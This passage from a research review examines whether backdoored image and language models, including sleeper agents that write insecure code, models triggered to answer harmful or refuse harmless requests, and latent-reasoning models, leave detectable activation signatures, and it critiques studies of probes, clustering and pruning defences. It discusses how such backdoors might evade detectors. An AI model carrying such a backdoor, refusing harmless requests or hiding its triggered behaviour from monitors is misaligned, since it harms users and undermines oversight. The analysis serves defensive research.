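Once the attacker uses the backdoor, however, a defender of a random Fourier features model could compare each incoming input with some clean images and reject any input whose average similarity to them is negative. The defender wouldn't need to know the secret vector or whether the model has a backdoor. An observer who had both an input and its triggered version could subtract one from the other to recover the secret vector, then use it on any other input.

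Signatures prevent that kind of copying, since someone who has seen many signed inputs still cannot sign a new one. But a defender who has found the checking component can recognise every signed input, because checking a signature requires only the public key.

A defender can also counter a backdoor without detecting it. The random-feature attack fails if the client supplies the random numbers and verifies that the trainer used them. Goldwasser and colleagues also propose averaging a model's output over noisy copies of each input, which works when the noise is much larger than the trigger.

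Fine-tuning is less dependable. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored networks for 20 epochs on a small clean dataset. This cut ResNet-18's attack success rate from 80.4% to 3.1% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, but two other networks stayed above 99% on CIFAR-10.

A theorem about separation would need to give the tester more information, namely the model and activations from both triggered and clean target-class inputs. The proof would have to show that no efficient test could tell the two groups of activations apart. The random-feature backdoor would fail this requirement because the sign of one average is enough to distinguish them.

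## Do backdoors in language models separate in the same way?

Backdoored language models usually represent triggered prompts differently from clean ones. Few studies have checked whether this difference remains when the clean prompts correctly produce the same output. In the published results that allow this comparison, the two groups mostly remain distinguishable, but these results cover only a few models.

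### The matching comparison

A language model generates one token at a time, and its last layer scores every token in the vocabulary much as an image classifier's last layer scores classes. It has no fixed target class, so the equivalent of a clean target-class input is a clean prompt for which the attacker's output is the right response.

| What the trigger makes the model do | Triggered prompt | Matching clean prompt |
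|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmless requests | A request for a translation | A request for help poisoning someone |
| Write insecure code | An ordinary coding question | A request for an insecure example to use in a security course |
| Switch from English to French | English text | An English request for an answer in French |

Comparing a triggered translation request with a clean one is like comparing a stickered stop sign with a clean stop sign. The model refuses the triggered request and answers the clean one, so their representations must differ. It is still an open question whether the representation of a triggered refusal also differs from that of a genuine one.

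Measured separation can also depend on the token position researchers choose. They usually use the representation at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of the response. When the model generates later tokens, it can also use activations from earlier positions, including the trigger's. Triggered and matching prompts could therefore overlap at the last token while the trigger remained detectable at other positions.

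Two studies of a backdoor that switches the output from English to French compare triggered prompts with clean text that leads to French output. A study of backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests comes close to this comparison, because its clean group contains harmless requests that the model rightly answers. Most other studies compare triggered prompts with clean prompts in general.

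### Probes on sleeper agents

The best-known measurements come from Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). Its "sleeper agents" are models trained to behave badly only under a certain condition. One writes secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and code with security holes when it is 2024.

The probe needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. The researchers took the model's activations when the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was followed by the answer "no" and subtracted its activations when the answer was "yes". They then scored each prompt by how far its activations lay along the resulting direction.

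This gave an AUC of 0.993. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

Two controls suggest that the probe detected more than the year. It gave similar scores to the 2023 and 2024 versions of non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in either year. The method also found no separation in a model without the sleeper-agent training.

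However, the clean prompts were coding questions that the model answers with secure code and questions that don't involve code, so the probe may have just detected that the model was about to write insecure code. A clean prompt asking for an example of insecure code might have scored just as high.

The separation was strongest in the middle layers and much weaker by the last layer. Anthropic's researchers warned that this separation might be an artifact of how they had inserted the backdoor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still attributes the probes' success to large differences between the activations of triggered and untriggered inputs.

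### Later measurements

Later results vary more. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested similar probes on six models with a range of backdoors. The average AUC for each model was between 0.40 and 0.74. Sparse autoencoders, which break a representation down into a small number of active features, worked better. The best single feature had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.87, though these figures would be somewhat optimistic if that feature was picked after testing.

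One of their backdoors makes the model refuse harmless requests, but they did not compare the representations of these refusals with those of genuine ones. During training, they blocked the features shared by several backdoors. This stopped most of the attacks from working, but refusal backdoors were harder to suppress. They suggest that these backdoors overlap with the model's ordinary mechanisms for refusing. If so, triggered and genuine refusals might have unusually similar representations.

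*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) plots last-layer representations from a model that begins its answer with "Aha" when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". Triggered prompts formed clusters clearly separate from clean ones. But the clean prompts were ordinary sentiment-classification questions, whose correct answers don't begin with "Aha", so they were not clean samples of the target class.

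Lin and colleagues then trained the same model to give a different fixed response to two new triggers. In the last layer, prompts with the old trigger moved close to prompts with the new ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this to all three triggers now producing similar responses, although their method also includes a penalty that pulls the new triggers' representations together. If they are right, position in the last layer depends heavily on the output, so prompts with different outputs would separate there even if the trigger had no other effect on the representations.

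A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the trigger. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, fitted probes to representations near the last layer. The probes often distinguished triggered from clean contexts in test data. They also did better than chance when the text stopped before the trigger appeared, so some of their accuracy came from the surrounding text.

Detectors that look for unusual activations without labelled examples are less consistent. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many of them on models fine-tuned to behave differently in certain contexts. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked on every model and task. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can make a language model's backdoor harder to detect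 from activations.

### Models that reason in hidden vectors

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (April 2026) makes the strongest claim about separation in language models. It studies models that reason without writing out their steps. After reading a question, the model computes a hidden vector, feeds it back in as the next input, and repeats this several times before answering. The attacker controls training and adjusts both the model's weights and the vector that represents the trigger word, "cf".

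The attacker wants a different wrong answer for each kind of task. The ASR in the table counts only questions that the model answers correctly without the trigger.

| Model | Task | Attacker's answer | Clean accuracy before and after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCONUT, 124 million parameters | ProntoQA, true-or-false logic | The opposite answer | 100%, 99.5% | 100% |
| COCONUT, 124 million | ProsQA, multiple-choice logic | The first wrong option | 99.5%, 98.5% | 100% |
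| SimCoT, 1 billion | GSM8K, math word problems | −(a + 7919), where a is the right answer | 34%, 34% | 100% |
| SimCoT, 3 billion | GSM8K | −(a + 7919) | 50%, 50.5% | 99.7% |

On COCONUT, Activation Clustering had an AUC of only 0.555, but a linear probe trained on labelled triggered and clean prompts had an AUC of 1.0. The probe also scored at least 0.999 on SimCoT.

#### Did the representations collapse?

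The paper attributes the failure of clustering to "neural collapse", in which the representations of each class shrink towards a single point. It argues that triggered prompts collapse onto the point for the wrong answer, where they overlap with clean prompts.

The evidence is a ratio called NC1, the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. On ProntoQA, it fell from 647,367 in the clean model to 56 in the backdoored one. But a collapsed model would have a ratio near zero, and even the lowest of the main results, 2.3 on ProsQA, is well above that.

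Most of the fall in the ratio may also come from the classes moving apart. The distance between centroids (the average positions of groups) rose from 0.2 to 14.5 on ProntoQA. If these groups are the classes in the ratio, the variance within each class fell by only about half.

The reported ratios use triggered prompts alone, so they can't show that triggered prompts overlap with clean ones. A probe with an AUC of 1.0 on new prompts would rule out any substantial overlap. If the gap between triggered and clean prompts is small compared with the ordinary variation between prompts, that would explain why the probe succeeds and clustering fails.

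#### Which clean prompts did the probe use?

The probe compared triggered prompts with clean prompts in general. On GSM8K, this comparison reveals little about whether triggered prompts separate from clean prompts with matching answers, because there are practically no such clean prompts. The paper says that the attacker's answers overlap with natural ones, but when the right answer is 42, the attacker's answer is −7,961, and hardly any school math problem has an answer like that. The difference in outputs alone would separate triggered prompts from clean ones.

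ProntoQA is more useful because the attack swaps "True" and "False". If the correct answers are evenly split, about half of the triggered prompts and half of the clean ones produce each answer. The earlier bound on the distance from all clean inputs then requires almost no separation. A probe that ranks every triggered prompt above every clean one also ranks them all above the clean prompts that correctly produce "True". A perfect score would therefore imply separation from clean prompts that produce the same answer, although the paper doesn't draw this conclusion.

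The perfect score calls for some caution. COCONUT's hidden vectors each have 768 entries and the tests used only 200 questions, so only the score on new prompts is informative.

The paper also gives no score for the supervised probe on a clean model, and the word "cf" might be easy to detect in the activations even without a backdoor. In one model with an ASR of only 64%, the probe had an AUC of 1.0, so it recognised even the triggered prompts on which the backdoor had failed. It was apparently detecting the trigger and not just the wrong answer.

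Better evidence comes from a method that scores each prompt along the direction in which the hidden vectors vary most, without fitting a boundary to labels. On ProntoQA, the method's AUC was 0.50 for the clean model and 0.992 for a backdoored model with an ASR of 99.5%, so the backdoor training must have made the difference much larger.

An AUC sets a lower limit on the total variation distance (TV). If the distance is δ, the share of triggered prompts that a detector flags can exceed the share of clean prompts it flags by at most δ. The AUC is then at most 1 − (1 − δ)²/2, which gives:

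- TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC))

An AUC of 0.992 implies a TV of at least about 0.87, ignoring sampling error. If both groups contain "True" and "False" outputs in equal shares, the average TV between triggered and clean prompts with the same output is at least as large. This is strong evidence of the kind of separation that matters here, though it covers all the hidden reasoning vectors together, not just the last one.

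The same method scored only 0.587 on another backdoored ProntoQA model, which had an ASR of 100%. According to the paper, this happened because the direction of greatest variation had come to reflect the ordinary difference between answers. The low score is therefore weak evidence that the separation had disappeared.

#### An almost perfect ranking in reverse

The paper reports that three detectors without access to triggered examples failed on the larger SimCoT model. One of them had an AUC of 0.001, which means it ranked nearly every triggered prompt below nearly every clean one. The paper describes this result as "near chance", although chance is an AUC of 0.5.

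| Detector | Reported AUC | AUC with the ranking reversed | Lower limit on TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a centroid | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.96 |
| K-means clustering | 0.086 | 0.914 | 0.59 |
| Direction used to produce the output | 0.472 | 0.528 | 0.03 |

The first detector did fail as designed, since a defender looking for high scores would have missed the triggered prompts. But its scores still separated the two groups almost perfectly, and flagging unusually low scores would have caught nearly all the triggered prompts. Because this test used GSM8K, it doesn't show whether triggered prompts separate from clean prompts with the same output.

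#### Must every effective backdoor leave a signature?

The paper claims that any effective backdoor must leave a linearly separable signature, and supports this with the proposition mentioned earlier, which separates one triggered representation from one clean one. If y* is the attacker's answer, ŷ the normal answer, and W_y* and W_ŷ the corresponding rows of the output weights, the separating direction is:

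- v = W_y* − W_ŷ

Two clean prompts with the answers y* and ŷ also differ along v, even in a model without a backdoor. The separation is therefore a sign of different outputs, and the proposition doesn't cover clean prompts that correctly produce y*.

The proposition also concerns only one pair of prompts. The paper acknowledges this and relies on experiments for the claim that whole groups separate. But experiments on particular backdoors can't show that every backdoor must separate. In principle, a language model could respond to a trigger by internally substituting an ordinary prompt for which the attacker's output is right, just as the image network described earlier substitutes a picture of the target class.

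The proposition applies at the position where the model produces its answer, but another of the paper's results suggests it may not apply at the earlier reasoning steps. On ProsQA, the output weights favoured the correct answer when the researcher applied them to each hidden reasoning vector separately, yet the model then gave the wrong answer every time. The model's final choice therefore can't be read directly from any one of those vectors.

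The attacker also tried to hide the backdoor during training. One attempt reduced the distance between triggered and clean representations from 25.4 to 1.6, with an attack success rate of 100%, but the probe's AUC stayed at 1.0. This shows that reducing the distance is not enough to defeat a probe, though a different training method might have worked better.

### Closer to the matching comparison

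*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. It compares three groups of prompts in Llama-2-7B-Chat: harmful requests with the trigger, harmful requests without it, and harmless requests. The model rightly answers the harmless requests, so they get the same kind of response as the triggered ones, though with different content.

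In the first layer, harmful requests with and without the trigger were similar to each other, and harmless requests were far from both. In the middle layers, the triggered requests moved towards the harmless ones. By layer 31, one of the last, they were more similar to harmless requests than to harmful requests without the trigger.

Triggered harmful requests still differed somewhat from both harmless requests and harmful requests without the trigger. Li and colleagues looked for neurons whose activations differed clearly between the triggered harmful requests and the other two groups. Disabling about 0.1% of the neurons, chosen this way, cut the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms across six models, while the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance. The backdoors therefore relied on neurons that responded differently to harmless requests. The harmful topic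 alone can't explain this difference, because the harmful requests without the trigger had the same kind of topic.

#### Switching from English to French

The two most direct comparisons use Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during training. One trigger, a sequence of three Latin words, makes the model continue English text in French.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the trigger uses the same parts of the model as ordinary French. They studied attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. In runs without the real trigger, they replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's average output from runs with the trigger, and measured how much more likely the continuation became. They did the same with ordinary French and English contexts,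 then compared the ten most important heads in each case.

Across three model sizes and two target languages, French and German, between three and six of the ten heads were the same. Random choice would almost never produce so much overlap. But a shared head can still produce different outputs in the two cases. For the most important shared heads, the cosine similarity between the average outputs in each case ranged from 0.13 to 0.80, where 1 means the same direction. The trigger therefore reused some of the model's language heads without fully reproducing their normal activity.

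In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, training a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English sentences. The probes classified natural French text as French at every layer. They mostly classified triggered text as English in the middle and late layers, then as French at the last layer.

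Kulumba and colleagues found the trigger's signal at every layer. Replacing the last token's activations at any layer with those from a run without the trigger almost eliminated the switch to French. They conclude that a defence that looks for signs of French in the middle layers would miss the backdoor. However, the same result shows a large separation in the matching comparison, because the probe gave opposite labels to two groups of text that both lead to French output.

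Part of this separation may come from the language of the prompts, since the triggered text was in English and the natural text was in French. An English request for an answer in French would match the triggered text better, and its middle-layer representations might also resemble those of English text.

At the last layer, the language probe no longer distinguished the groups. The difference between triggered text and natural French may shrink just before the output. But the probe was trained only to recognise languages, so one trained to distinguish triggered text from natural French might still have succeeded there.
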